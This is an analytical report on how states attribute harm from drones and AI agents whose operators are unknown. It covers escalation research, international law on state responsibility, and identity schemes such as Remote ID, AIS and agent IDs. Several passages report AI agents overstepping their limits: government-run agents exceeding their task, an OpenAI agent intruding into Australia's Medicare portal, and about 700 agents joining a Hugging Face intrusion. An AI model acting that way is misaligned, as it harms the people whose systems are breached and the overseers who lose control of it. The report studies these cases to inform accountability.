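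On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences firing at Ukrainian drones near Grozny damaged an Azerbaijani airliner by mistake. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Azerbaijan's president accused Russia of trying to cover up the cause, and relations between the two countries deteriorated badly, but they did not fight.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, found that the consequences of a mistake depend heavily on whether the aircraft has a crew. Seven teams, of 28 players in total, had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The scenario was identical except that four teams had lost a drone and three had lost a plane with four people aboard. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost the plane did. If chance alone had decided which three teams chose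 strikes, the probability of this split would be 1 in 35.

In a survey of 158 American officers, respondents also wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

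The players always knew who had fired, so the games do not test how people respond to an unknown attacker. They suggest that shooting down an unidentified drone is fairly safe if it really is a drone. A crew can reduce the risk of a mistake by checking flight data, having a pilot or camera look at the target, and waiting until airliners have left the area. Closing an airport may therefore prevent escalation, even if it looks like an overreaction.

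### Many small incidents and one large response

A government may tolerate a series of small attacks and then respond to all of them at once. Pressure to respond builds with each incident, and leaders promise to act next time. The next incident then sets off a much larger response than that incident alone would have justified.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission. According to the minutes that Lin-Greenberg cites, President John F. Kennedy said that if more planes came under fire, the United States should attack the missile sites. Kennedy had decided not to retaliate for the first loss, but a second unauthorised shot could have led to an attack on Soviet forces.

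One team in the drone wargames made a similar plan. It responded to the loss of a drone with diplomacy, but threatened to use force the next time. It also decided to escort later drone flights with fighter jets, so the next incident would have put pilots in danger. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses make it hard for a state to carry out its operations.

When the attackers are unknown, a promise to respond to the next incident can let an outsider start the conflict. The next drone might belong to a hobbyist, or to a third party exploiting the promise. Deep Cuts adds that political tension and heavy media attention increase the pressure to act on faulty assessments. Adding up weak evidence can make those assessments worse. If investigators suspect Russia of each of 20 incidents mainly because they suspect it of the other 19, they have much less evidence than 20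 independent cases would provide.

A government can reduce the pressure by judging each incident separately and making small responses as it goes, such as expelling a diplomat or moving air defences. It can also say in advance what it will not tolerate. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) studied such warnings in a wargame called Tantalus, which 1,090 people played in 394 games. Players chose an action, heard any threats from other players, and could then change their minds before acting. Threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned physical attack, but players made threats much less often when they faced a cyberattack.

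Booth and Reddie conclude that states are neglecting a useful tool. That seems right when the rival is known, as in Tantalus, where a player could address a threat to a named opponent. But a government facing an unknown operator has to warn everyone and may not be able to carry out the threat against anyone.

### Defences that react first

Automated defences can act before anyone has time to ask who was responsible. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed an American Navy pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Britain and the United States were allies and could investigate together, but a rival whose pilot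 died in the same way might retaliate without waiting for an investigation.

Automated retaliation would be riskier in cyberspace, where attackers routinely work through other people's computers. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told Wired in 2014 that the NSA was developing a program called MonsterMind that could block attacks and strike back without human involvement. He pointed out that the computers it struck might belong to an innocent country. An automatic counterattack during Solar Sunrise could have hit Emirnet or Harvard.

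RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a future crisis in Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also gave their systems more autonomy to show resolve, and so relied on the systems more as the crisis grew more dangerous. This was a single game with no comparison group, so it can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

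A larger experiment also suggests that governments may turn to automation in a crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reports a wargame with 580 players about cyber threats to nuclear weapons. Players who feared that hackers had compromised their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but some responded by automating launch decisions or giving them to lower-ranking commanders. Fear of a hidden attacker could therefore lead a careful government to set up a launch system that is prone to firing by mistake.

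Generous and colleagues warn that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. They have no real case to cite. Whether or not they are right, a fairly easy precaution is to let software block traffic and isolate machines on its owner's network, but require a person to approve anything that affects someone else's. Requiring approval is harder in air defence, where a crew may have less than a minute to stop a missile.

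### Evidence that uncertainty restrains

Uncertainty about who attacked may also prevent escalation. A leader who would look weak for not responding to an open attack by a known enemy can look prudent by waiting for the facts after an unexplained one, and may even welcome the doubt. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) calls researchers who think cyber operations rarely lead to war "doubters" and their opponents "worriers". In a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, Erica Lonergan says that research has recently moved opinion towards the doubters.

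Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 1,000 Americans on how to respond to cyberattacks and conventional attacks that did the same damage. Respondents were less willing to retaliate for the cyberattacks. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that many opposed even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike.

Their reluctance might have come from the use of computers or from the secrecy that usually surrounds hacking. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) tried to separate these explanations with a survey experiment on the public. It varied whether an attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how sure the government was of the attacker, and how long identification took. The amount of damage made no clear difference. People were less willing to retaliate against both cyber and physical attacks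 when attribution was uncertain or late, so the finding should also apply to an unidentified drone.

The same researchers found this reluctance after a real attack. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, reports that 42% of Americans wanted offensive retaliation for the hack, compared with more than two thirds for a physical theft of data.

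Public support for retaliating against a cyberattack depends on who the suspect is as well as how certain the attribution is. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical cyberattacks and responses. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives an example in which intelligence agencies were 70% sure that China was responsible for one attack and 40% sure that Britain was responsible for another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, but respondents were more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to allies than to rivals.

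This may be a mistake. If the agencies already took China's record into account in reaching 70%, a voter who becomes more suspicious because of that record counts it twice. Voters might still have a good reason to treat the countries differently, since wrongly punishing an ally can do more damage than wrongly punishing a rival.

The public is more willing to support retaliation when an attack kills people. *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* (Kreps) found that casualties raised support for air strikes the most. Agreement between Democrats and Republicans about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it raised support for a wider range of responses. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people television news reports of attacks. The reports of cyberattacks produced strong support for military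 retaliation only when the attacks killed someone.

These surveys probably overstate how strongly uncertainty restrains people, because researchers tell respondents exactly how sure the government is. A real minister seldom gives a percentage and may sound certain with much less evidence.

### When a deniable attack gets a stronger answer

The 735 cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's study were more willing to escalate. They all read about an attack that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers varied whether the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no stated sponsor, and whether the attack was cyber or armed. They counted a response as escalation if it used armed force after a cyber attack or targeted a state after an attack by insurgents.

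By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed one. Part of the gap comes from the measure itself, because a cadet could not escalate beyond an armed attack by a state. But the researchers also compared the answers with random choices. Cadets escalated more often than random choice would produce after a cyberattack by Iranian-backed insurgents (54% compared with 43%), and less often after an armed attack by the same group (9% compared with 29%).

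Most cadets still avoided the most dangerous option. When the Iranian army had attacked, 27% wanted an armed strike on Iran, compared with 7% when the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran.

The cadets could retaliate against the insurgents instead of Iran. A drone that flies away or an AI agent on a rented server may leave no such target, and a government that wants to retaliate must then choose between doing nothing and striking the state it suspects. Nobody has tested this choice directly, so the cadets' restraint towards Iran is weak evidence of how a government would behave when it has no visible attacker to punish.

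### Which conditions favour restraint

Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis without using military force. The Institute for Defense Analyses objects that evidence from ordinary disputes between rivals cannot show what happens when someone uses a cyber operation during a crisis. The objection is strong because most of the record on cyber retaliation comes from periods in which neither side expected a war, and an intrusion that looks like spying in a quiet period may look like preparation for an attack in a crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, likewise argue that cyber conflict can relieve pressure in some conditions and spark an armed conflict in others.

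Restraint is most likely when nobody has died, the two states are not already in a crisis, and leaders have not promised a particular response. Leaders also need to believe that waiting will not leave them open to a worse attack. Solar Sunrise met only some of these conditions, since the United States was preparing for a possible war. Two people died at Przewodów, next to a war zone, but the evidence came quickly enough that leaders were not uncertain for long.

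Uncertainty about who carried out an attack also restrains leaders only if they recognize it. In wargames run by Schneider and colleagues, overconfidence was more dangerous than fear, because players who trusted their own cyberattacks against an opponent's nuclear forces planned more aggressive campaigns. The United States may have been wrongly sure who had attacked it when it bombed Kataib Hezbollah in December 2019.

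## What international law says when the operator is unknown

A state that bombs the wrong country breaks international law, even if it made an honest mistake. The rules on when a harmful act counts as a state's own are therefore important. The main ones are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that states and courts widely accept the ones on attribution as binding custom. Two lawyers working in China and two working in Europe wrote the report, which records where they disagree.

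A state is responsible for an act if the act is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A minister's public accusation does not establish either condition.

### When an act counts as the state's own

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Organs include armies, intelligence agencies, ministries and local authorities.

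Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had used their position as officers. But an officer who hacks purely for private gain acts as a private person. Spain defended the rule in 1898 by pointing out that victims could seldom prove whether an official had acted on orders. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, since a victim can rarely see what the operator told the agent to do.

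The acts of private people and companies are not normally acts of the state. Under Article 8, they count as acts of the state if the person or company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to do a government's work, such as a security firm with official powers to defend national networks.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an act afterwards by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the occupation had become Iran's act. Approving of an act or benefiting from it is not enough, so a government that quietly reads documents a hacker stole does not become responsible for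 the theft under this rule.

### Effective control and overall control

For hired hackers, the hard question is usually what "control" means. In the 1980s the United States paid, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its support but not for the contras' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

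In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It required only that a state have "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state helps plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as providing money and equipment.

| What the state did | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
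| Tolerated or praised the group | No | No |
| Paid and equipped it | No | No |
| Also helped to plan and supervise its operations in general | No | Yes, if the group is organised |
| Controlled the particular operation and could have stopped it | Yes | Yes |

Most courts and scholars still prefer the effective control test. The International Law Commission points out that Tadić concerned one man's criminal guilt and which laws of war applied, not a state's responsibility. Chen and colleagues think overall control may suit cyber operations better, because states deliberately keep their distance from the hackers they help. But they think it is too early to say that the law has changed.

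Adopting the overall control test would help less in attributing the actions of AI agents to a state than those of militias. The test covers only organised groups, and many hacker collectives are too loosely organised to qualify. It also doesn't cover individuals, and a lone operator using AI agents has already broken into several Mexican government bodies.

### A stray drone, a government's agent and a company's agent

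If an air force launches a drone at an enemy target and it drifts into a neutral country, the flight is the launching state's act, because the air force is a state organ. Entering another country's airspace without permission normally violates its sovereignty, even if the entry was unintentional. The launching state may plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that made it impossible to comply. According to the International Law Commission (2001), the plea fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk. Merely contributing to the situation does not rule out the plea. Ukraine could argue that Russian jamming drove its drones into Estonia, but after 39 such flights, Estonia could reply that Ukraine knew the risk and kept launching. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still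 have to pay for the damage.

Lack of authorisation is a poor defence when a government body's AI agent exceeds its task, as happened at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the British government, so running the agents was Britain's conduct. Whether Britain also breached an obligation is less clear, because the agents mostly approached private people and nobody found any real-world harm. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that cyber operations break no separate rule of sovereignty if they fall short of intervening in another state's affairs, though many governments disagree. Britain would have had a much weaker case if the agents had disabled a foreign ministry's network.

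OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that the US government directed the company's agent to intrude into Australia's Medicare portal. The intrusion was therefore not legally an act of the United States. Government ownership of a company would not alone change this, but it could if the government used its ownership to bring about a particular result.

Responsibility is harder to determine if a government hires the company. A state that gives outsiders lawful instructions is generally not responsible if they carry out those instructions unlawfully. Under the International Law Commission's approach, the question is whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If an intelligence service pays a company to find out a rival's negotiating position and the company's agent breaks into a ministry, the intrusion looks incidental. If the agent then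 wipes a hospital's records, that looks like a separate act. The service would still be responsible if it had effective control of the operation, even if the agent ignored particular instructions.

Britain can therefore be responsible for one agent's behaviour while the United States is not responsible for similar behaviour by another. This gives governments a reason to have contractors run risky agents.

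### Organ, instrument or neither?

The International Law Commission wrote its articles with people in mind, and lawyers disagree about where software fits.

One view is that software is an instrument, like a missile, so its effects are attributed to whoever launched it. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that if a state organ fields a cyber weapon, Article 4 applies whether a person or a machine carried out the individual action. Other lawyers accept this for ordinary autonomous weapons but would treat a system that can change its own rules of operation as something like a state organ. The state would then be responsible even when the system acts against instructions, as it is when a soldier does.

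Chen and colleagues warn that systems acting with little or no human intervention make it harder to identify the human agency on which responsibility traditionally depends. Someone could go further and argue that an unforeseeable act by software is nobody's conduct, so the state would be responsible only for carelessness in launching or supervising the system.

It makes little practical difference whether a government body's AI agent counts as an instrument or an organ, because the state is responsible either way. Treating it as neither would favour the operators that understand their agents least, because they could most easily call the result unforeseeable. It would also bring back the problem Spain identified, because victims would have to prove what happened inside the operator's organisation. Calling software an organ would not help the victims of a private company's agent, because the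 agent's conduct would still need a link to a state.

### Corfu Channel and the duty of due diligence

A victim can sometimes win a case against a state without finding out who attacked. On 22 October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines itself, or that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's collusion. The ICJ (1949) found neither claim proved. Britain's main witness said he had seen two Yugoslav ships load mines and leave port, but he had not seen them lay any. The court wrote that the people who laid the mines "remain unknown".

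In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held Albania responsible, although the court refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines merely from its control of the waters. Because that control also prevented Britain from collecting direct evidence, the court allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, provided this left no reasonable doubt.

The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the minelayers would have passed about 500 metres from the shore. The court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers could see and hear it. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Albania had therefore broken its duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to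 violate other states' rights, and it had failed to warn the ships. The court later ordered it to pay Britain about £844,000.

Lawyers often call this duty due diligence. An AI agent on a rented server is much harder to notice than a minelayer below a lookout post, so a victim will seldom be able to infer that the host government knew about it. But the victim can tell the host government and ask for help, and a government that ignores the request can no longer say it didn't know. Thailand, for example, could have sent China such a request with the address of the Hong Kong server used to attack the Thai finance ministry.

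The duty does not require a state to stop what it cannot discover. The United States could hardly have stopped OpenAI's agent in June 2026, because OpenAI itself did not know what the agent had done. Agents can also move between servers in different countries faster than governments answer requests.

States have not agreed on how far the duty extends to networks. The European lawyers working with Chen hold that a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that starts in or passes through its networks. Their Chinese colleagues emphasise that an attack's origin is not enough to blame a state, and that the accuser must supply the evidence. The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace include a similar expectation.

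### How much proof a victim needs

International law has no settled standard of proof for blaming a state. The ICJ has required something close to certainty for the gravest charges. Outside court, the prevailing view is that a state needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. This resembles the retaliation formula, in which the confidence required rises with the harm a mistake would cause, but no legal text gives a percentage. In its published position, Germany calls for "a sufficient level of confidence". Estonia calls for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, and Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard.

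The European lawyers say international law sets no particular standard of proof for a state that responds on its own, but the state acts unlawfully if it turns out to be wrong about who was responsible. The Chinese lawyers think the state must meet some evidential threshold before it acts. The European position seems to allow a state to respond on thin evidence if it happens to guess correctly, which makes it a weak restraint when no one may ever establish who was responsible.

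The Chinese and European lawyers also disagree about whether a state may base a public accusation on evidence it obtained illegally, for example by hacking the suspect. The Chinese lawyers would not allow this, while the Europeans would, though the state would still have to answer for the hacking. The Corfu Channel case gives the Europeans some support. Britain had swept mines from Albanian waters without permission, and the ICJ condemned the sweep but relied on the evidence from it.

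No government that has published its position accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence. Russia has said that states should not publicly blame one another without evidence.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A victim state can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, without proving anything. It also generally does not need to know who launched a drone before jamming it in its own airspace.

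A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling another state's servers, but is allowed in response to that state's own wrongful act. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) permit countermeasures only against the responsible state, and only to make it meet its obligations. Countermeasures must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must not involve armed force.

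A victim that misidentifies the responsible state has no such justification, and its response is itself a wrongful act. Even a correct attribution may not justify a response that affects a third state. If Iraq had been behind the Solar Sunrise intrusions, that would not have justified the United States in disabling Emirnet, which was in the United Arab Emirates.

Countermeasures are of little use against an act that nobody ordered and that is already over. If the operator's government has shut down the agent, handed over its logs and paid for the damage, the victim has nothing left to demand. Countermeasures may be more useful against a host state that knowingly lets an attack continue, because the victim then has to prove only what the host knew and failed to do.

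A state can plead necessity without knowing who is responsible for the harm. If an agent on a foreign server were shutting down hospitals and the host government could not be reached, the victim state might lawfully disable the server. This would have to be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it could not seriously damage another state's essential interests. The plea would fail if the victim could have unplugged its own machines instead. Necessity cannot justify an armed attack, and even if the plea succeeds, the victim may owe the server's owner compensation.

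### Self-defence against an unidentified attacker

The Oil Platforms case shows how much proof a court may demand before it accepts a claim of self-defence. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and injured six people. Three days later the United States attacked two Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the Samuel B. Roberts, and injured ten sailors. Four days later American forces attacked more platforms and destroyed two Iranian frigates. Iran denied responsibility for the missile and the mine, and suggested that Iraq was to blame.

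The ICJ (2003) ruled that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for the missile and mine attacks on two ships, and had not done so. The United States had no fragments of the missile, its satellite images were unclear, and its main witness had given his statement ten years after the attack. The evidence about the mine was stronger, because other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those of mines on an Iranian ship. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq were laying mines. It also gave little weight to news and shipping reports that blamed Iran, because they might all have relied on one original source.

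Even assuming that Iran was behind all the incidents before the first American strikes, the court found that together they did not amount to an armed attack. It noted that the missile could not have been aimed specifically at the Sea Isle City, and that nobody had shown the mines were meant for American ships. If self-defence requires that an attack be aimed at the state invoking it, which is contested, a stray drone or an AI agent that departed from its instructions would rarely justify it. Force must also be necessary, which is hard to argue once an accident is over.

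The ruling came more than 15 years after the strikes, and the case reached the court only because of a 1955 treaty between the two countries. Most governments that retaliate against a suspected operator will never have to prove their case to a judge, but the ruling still matters to those that want allies to accept their claim of self-defence.

### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a framework for attributing AI-driven cyber operations. It has three findings, none of which implies another:

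- **Technical:** forensic evidence shows that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation.
- **Operational:** a documented authorisation identifies the unit or commander who set up and activated the system.
- **Command:** the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its unlawful use.

They apply it to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China kept hidden access to American infrastructure:

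| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon | Weak | Undocumented | Cannot be resolved |

In their framework, Malik and colleagues rightly look for the decision to deploy a system rather than for a human behind each action. They also rightly apply Article 4 to a state's own cyber forces. Many writers apply Article 8 instead, which would needlessly require proof that the state controlled the particular operation.

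The technical finding, however, combines what the system was with who was using it. Identifying the system does not always identify its user, as when Turla used stolen Iranian tools.

The standard for an operational finding is too strict for a foreign victim, because the sponsor holds the authorisation record and has good reason to hide it. The United States charged named GRU officers over NotPetya, yet Malik and colleagues still classify its operational attribution as undocumented. Under Article 4, showing that the GRU carried out the attack would be enough to establish Russia's responsibility, even without a record of who authorised it.

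The command finding concerns an individual's criminal guilt, which is difficult to establish and which a victim does not have to prove before taking countermeasures against a state. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2004 that a commander's awareness of some risk, however low, was not enough. The International Criminal Court's statute has a broader "should have known" test for military commanders, but a fast autonomous system may give no warning before it does harm. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

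Nayak and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the framework, propose treaty language that could weaken existing law. A state would not be responsible if its system had scored high enough for human control but then acted outside its programmed limits. Under Article 7, a state is responsible even when one of its organs disobeys instructions. None of the 11 past operations they score comes close to the required level, so the exemption would seldom apply, but it would cover the kind of act that a victim finds hardest to distinguish from an attack.

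Malik and colleagues also want governments to notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous system that could affect civilian infrastructure. They examined such committees in six democracies and found that at most one, the American system of intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert intelligence operations. A government that later claimed its agent had exceeded its orders would have a dated record outside the executive to support the claim. A victim would not learn from the notice who had attacked it.

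## Making drones, ships and AI agents identify themselves

Victims could find out much sooner who harmed them if drones, ships and AI agents carried an identity that investigators could check. Aircraft have carried identifying marks for more than a century, ships and many small drones broadcast an identity by radio, and several governments and standards bodies want AI agents to do something similar. Most attackers won't comply with identification rules, but if nearly everyone else does, investigators will have far fewer suspects.

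### Aircraft marks

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it. On international flights the aircraft must display its nationality and registration marks, which for Danish aircraft begin with OY. If another government asks who owns an aircraft, the state that registered it has to answer. Most later identification schemes also use a short public mark and keep the owner's details in a register.

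Article 8 of the convention forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another state's territory without that state's special permission. The convention covers only civil aircraft, so its marking rule does not bind aircraft in military, customs and police service, which it counts as state aircraft. State aircraft still need permission to enter another country, so a Russian military drone that flies over Poland without permission breaks the rules whether or not it carries a mark.

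### Remote ID

Nobody can read a painted number on a small drone at night, so the United States and the European Union require many drones to broadcast an identity. The American system, Remote ID, works in three steps:

1. The owner registers the drone with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Recreational drones of up to 250 grams are exempt.
2. In flight, the drone broadcasts an identifier, usually its serial number, along with its position, altitude and speed. It also gives the position of the pilot's controls or, if it uses an add-on transmitter, the take-off point.
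3. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcast over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only the FAA can connect the identifier to a name and address, which it can share with the police.

The FAA began enforcing its Remote ID rule for drones in March 2024. European rules took effect that January and also require drones to broadcast their operator's registration number, but they exempt many older and home-built drones in the lowest-risk category. A pilot who ignores the American rule can still fly the drone but risks a fine or the loss of a licence.

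A drone's Remote ID signal carries a few kilometres at best, so the police need a receiver close to the drone and have to know how to use it. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that the state and local police it interviewed knew little about Remote ID. Compliance is also hard to measure, because a receiver cannot count the drones that don't broadcast. Researchers have to count those drones with radar or another sensor and compare the two counts.

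The American rule does not require drones to sign their broadcasts cryptographically, so someone with a cheap programmable radio can fake broadcasts from drones that do not exist or give a false location for a pilot.

### How crews defeat AIS

All passenger ships, and other ships of at least 300 gross tons on international voyages, must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A moving ship broadcasts its position every few seconds, with an identity number issued by the country whose flag it flies. Larger ships also have a number from the International Maritime Organization that stays with the hull when the name, owner or flag changes. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the signals, and satellites collect them far from land.

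A captain may lawfully switch AIS off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example near pirates. A crew can also falsify the ship's position or use another ship's identity, sometimes that of a tanker that has already been scrapped. The receiver cannot check the identity because AIS messages carry no digital signature.

Outsiders can also fake the AIS track of someone else's ship. In June 2021 AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Anyone relying on AIS alone would have mistaken the false tracks for a NATO provocation.

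A ship that broadcasts its true identity and position can be easy to find. After a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia ruptured in October 2023, investigators compared the time of the damage with AIS tracks and soon identified the container ship Newnew Polar Bear. China later acknowledged that the ship had caused the damage but called it an accident in a storm. The AIS tracks could not show whether the crew meant to drag the anchor.

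### An identity for each agent

Unlike a ship, an AI agent has no hull that can carry a number, and its behaviour varies too much to identify it, as *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, points out. Someone therefore has to issue it an identity.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest that deployers, the companies that run AI systems for their users, should do this. Each ID would belong to one instance of a system, roughly one session with one user:

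1. When a user starts an agent, the deployer generates an identifier for that instance and attaches information such as the system's past incidents.
2. The agent presents the ID to the services it contacts, such as a bank or a telephone company.
3. If the agent misbehaves, the service reports the ID to the deployer, which can shut the agent down and trace the user. The police might need a warrant to get the user's name.

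The deployer would also link each agent's ID to the ID of the agent that started it. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to a METR finding cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hugging Face might have learned from 700 unlinked IDs that OpenAI was the deployer, but not that all the agents came from a single test.

An agent without an ID could still use services under this proposal, though a service might limit how many requests it could make.

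An ID need not reveal a person's name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's legal identity and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They also propose giving agents separate channels, which a service could close in an emergency without shutting out human users.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a stricter system, with a working prototype. The system uses biometrics to confirm the operator's identity and a cryptographic proof to confirm that the agent is running the registered program. This would make it difficult to swap in different code unnoticed. But an agent can do harm while running the program its operator registered, so the proof would not show whether anyone intended the harm.

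### Signing web requests

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a simpler method that is already being developed as an internet standard. The paper is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the secret key. Any website can then fetch the public key and check the signature, even if it has never dealt with the operator.

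The signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the request but, according to the draft, does not identify who operates the agent. An operator can also abandon one web address and start again at another. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse the signature on the same website until it expires, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

These weaknesses are serious if the aim is to catch a spy, but Meunier and Major designed the system for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. If a signature came from an address that a known company controls, a victim would know whom to contact.

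Each website decides how to treat unsigned requests. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends turning away agents without a valid signature from their operator. But some agents work inside a person's own browser, and Loosemore acknowledges that a website may be unable to tell them from that person. The briefing therefore also recommends limiting what any visitor can do, for example by capping spending and requiring a fresh confirmation before an important action.

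### Customer checks and logs

Companies that supply models or computing power can identify a customer before the customer runs an agent. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to some of its models.

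A victim cannot check these records directly, and the log search that Chocron and colleagues propose works only if the provider has kept them. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, so a provider that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to search. Keeping logs longer helps investigators but leaves more private conversations for a hacker to steal.

The main proposals differ most in what happens to an agent that has no identity:

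| Identity | Who issues it | Who can check it | What happens to an agent without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | The company running the AI system | Services the agent contacts | It may face tighter limits |
| Signed web requests | The operator, by publishing a key | Any website | Each website decides |
| Customer account | The model or cloud company | That company, and authorities with legal powers | It cannot use that company's model or machines |
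| Registration under the proposed AI AGENT Act | The US Federal Trade Commission registers the agent's provider | Large online platforms | Platforms may refuse it |

### What governments proposed in 2026

U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill mainly covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. A June draft would require providers of these agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to give registered agents access on fair terms, but could refuse unregistered ones. The agents would keep real-time records of their actions and show them to their users on request.

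The draft would therefore do little to help a victim like Services Australia, which runs no such platform and would not be the agent's user. It also lets the commission accept what providers say about themselves when they register. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes the register as one for "trusted AI agents", but such a label can attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan et al. (2025) cite evidence that websites with a certain privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

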